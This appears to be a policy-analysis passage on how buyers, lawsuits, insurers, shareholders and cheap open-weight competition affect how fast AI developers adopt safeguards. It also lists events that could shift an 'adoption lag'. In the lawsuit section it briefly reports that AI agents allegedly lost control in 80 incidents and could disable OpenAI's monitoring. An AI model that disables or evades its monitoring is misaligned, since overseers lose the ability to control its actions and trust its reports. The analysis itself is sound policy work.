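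Buyers can be effective when the danger affects them. Anthropic, a customer of outside testers, resumed their hacking tests only once its new rules were in place. AI agents on phones put Signal users' messages at risk, so Signal blocked screenshots of its app. This protected users without any AI developer adopting a safeguard, though Signal's president said the remedy was incomplete.

Customers pay more readily for reliability than for protection against catastrophe because they can observe reliability and benefit from it directly. Each customer's share of the benefit from preventing a catastrophe can be tiny. Suppose a filter costs each of a million customers $1 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. The filter costs $1 million a year in total and prevents an expected $10 million in damage. But if the damage would fall evenly on 8 billion people,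 each customer's share of the benefit is about a tenth of a cent.

Better information would help customers observe such protection, but it wouldn't raise their share of the benefit. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example of how little customers can currently observe. Anthropic deployed its first models with the filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Customers had no way of noticing this gap, and the public learned of it from Anthropic's Risk Report in August. The May 2025 adoption date is still right for the public service, but not for all of the company's use of its models.

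Consumers sometimes reward a company for protecting other people, if the issue is visible enough. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department. Within days, Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps, and Altman said OpenAI would add explicit limits on domestic surveillance to its agreement.

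This is good evidence that public attention can shorten the adoption lag for a contractual promise to days. It is weaker evidence about technical safeguards, because people were reacting to a public quarrel that was easy to follow. A download ranking also doesn't show how many users stayed or paid. And the Pentagon, which was a buyer too, tried to punish Anthropic for its restrictions.

### Lawsuits

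Courts can make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants.

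If a court counted each of the 80 incidents in which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000. A different count could produce a far larger sum, but a binding order on how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. No court has ruled yet, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported the incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

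Liability can both encourage and discourage disclosure. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents but had made only 27 public. Suing over that gap gives companies a reason to disclose more. But AP's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that the state also cites OpenAI's own reports that agents could disable its monitoring, so a cautious lawyer at a rival might advise publishing less. Clear legal protection for prompt, complete incident reports would reduce this problem.

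Most of the American state cases concern harm to users. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults, including dangerous medical advice. British Columbia's suit over a school shooting instead alleges that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). If courts accept such claims, developers will have more reason to protect people who don't use their products. But a lawsuit comes too late to prevent a catastrophe, and the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

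### Insurers and shareholders

Insurance could turn a developer's risk of a lawsuit into an upfront cost. An insurer might charge less if the developer monitors its evaluations, or refuse cover unless an auditor has checked its sandboxes. The adoption lag would then shorten for every developer that wanted the policy.

Insurers can also leave the market. In late 2025, some large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. Under an exclusion, the developer still bears its own losses, but no insurer checks its safeguards. Even insurers willing to offer coverage would cap their payouts, so their premiums would reflect the risk of a breach like Hugging Face's better than the risk of a pandemic.

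Public share offerings can help because the company must tell investors about risks that could seriously affect its business. A prospectus might reveal incidents or safeguards that the company had never published. But shareholders mainly care about losses to the company, and they may press it to release models sooner.

Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and still had no published safety framework in June. That gives no sign that the listing sped up a framework, but one company over five months is little evidence about listings in general.

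### Competition from cheap open-weight models

OpenAI's estimate of its monitoring costs makes the problem of price competition easier to judge. Suppose two companies each spend $1 on computing power to serve the same request, and one adds monitoring that raises its cost by 20 percent, to $1.20. Customers who care mostly about price will tend to choose the other company, especially if both models do the work equally well. OpenAI's estimate is for its internal research, so monitoring a commercial service might cost more or less.

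An open-weight developer doesn't need to compete on hosting, because other companies can run its model and decide which filters to pay for. The heavy use of Chinese models on OpenRouter gives their developers a reason to release stronger models sooner, which shortens the capability lag.

Low prices could also reduce the leaders' income and slow their research. So far, there is little evidence that price competition has led closed developers to remove safeguards. OpenAI added its expensive monitoring while these rivals were growing. Smaller companies may face more pressure because they have less money to pay for safeguards.

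The breach may even have helped open-weight developers commercially, since Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help with its investigation.

### Events to watch

Each event below would be likely to move the lag ratio in the direction shown, if other things stayed the same.

| Event | Lag ratio | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Meta or xAI extends live monitoring to internal evaluations | Falls | Months from 18 August 2026 to the date an outside evaluator confirms it is running |
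| A leader pauses and its followers don't | Rises | Days of delay to the leader's model, compared with followers' release dates |
| An open-weight model matches OpenAI's July research model at hacking | Rises if it comes within four months | Months from July 2026 to the same result on the same private tests |
| A court orders OpenAI to change its testing | Falls if rivals follow | Number of other developers that make the same change within six months |
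| Insurers require audited safeguards | Falls | Share of frontier developers with such a policy, and the date each safeguard passed its audit |
| A price war leads developers to reduce monitoring | Rises | Share of model activity monitored before and after the price cuts |
| A large buyer requires protection for third parties in its contracts | Falls | Months from the new contract terms to each supplier's verified compliance |
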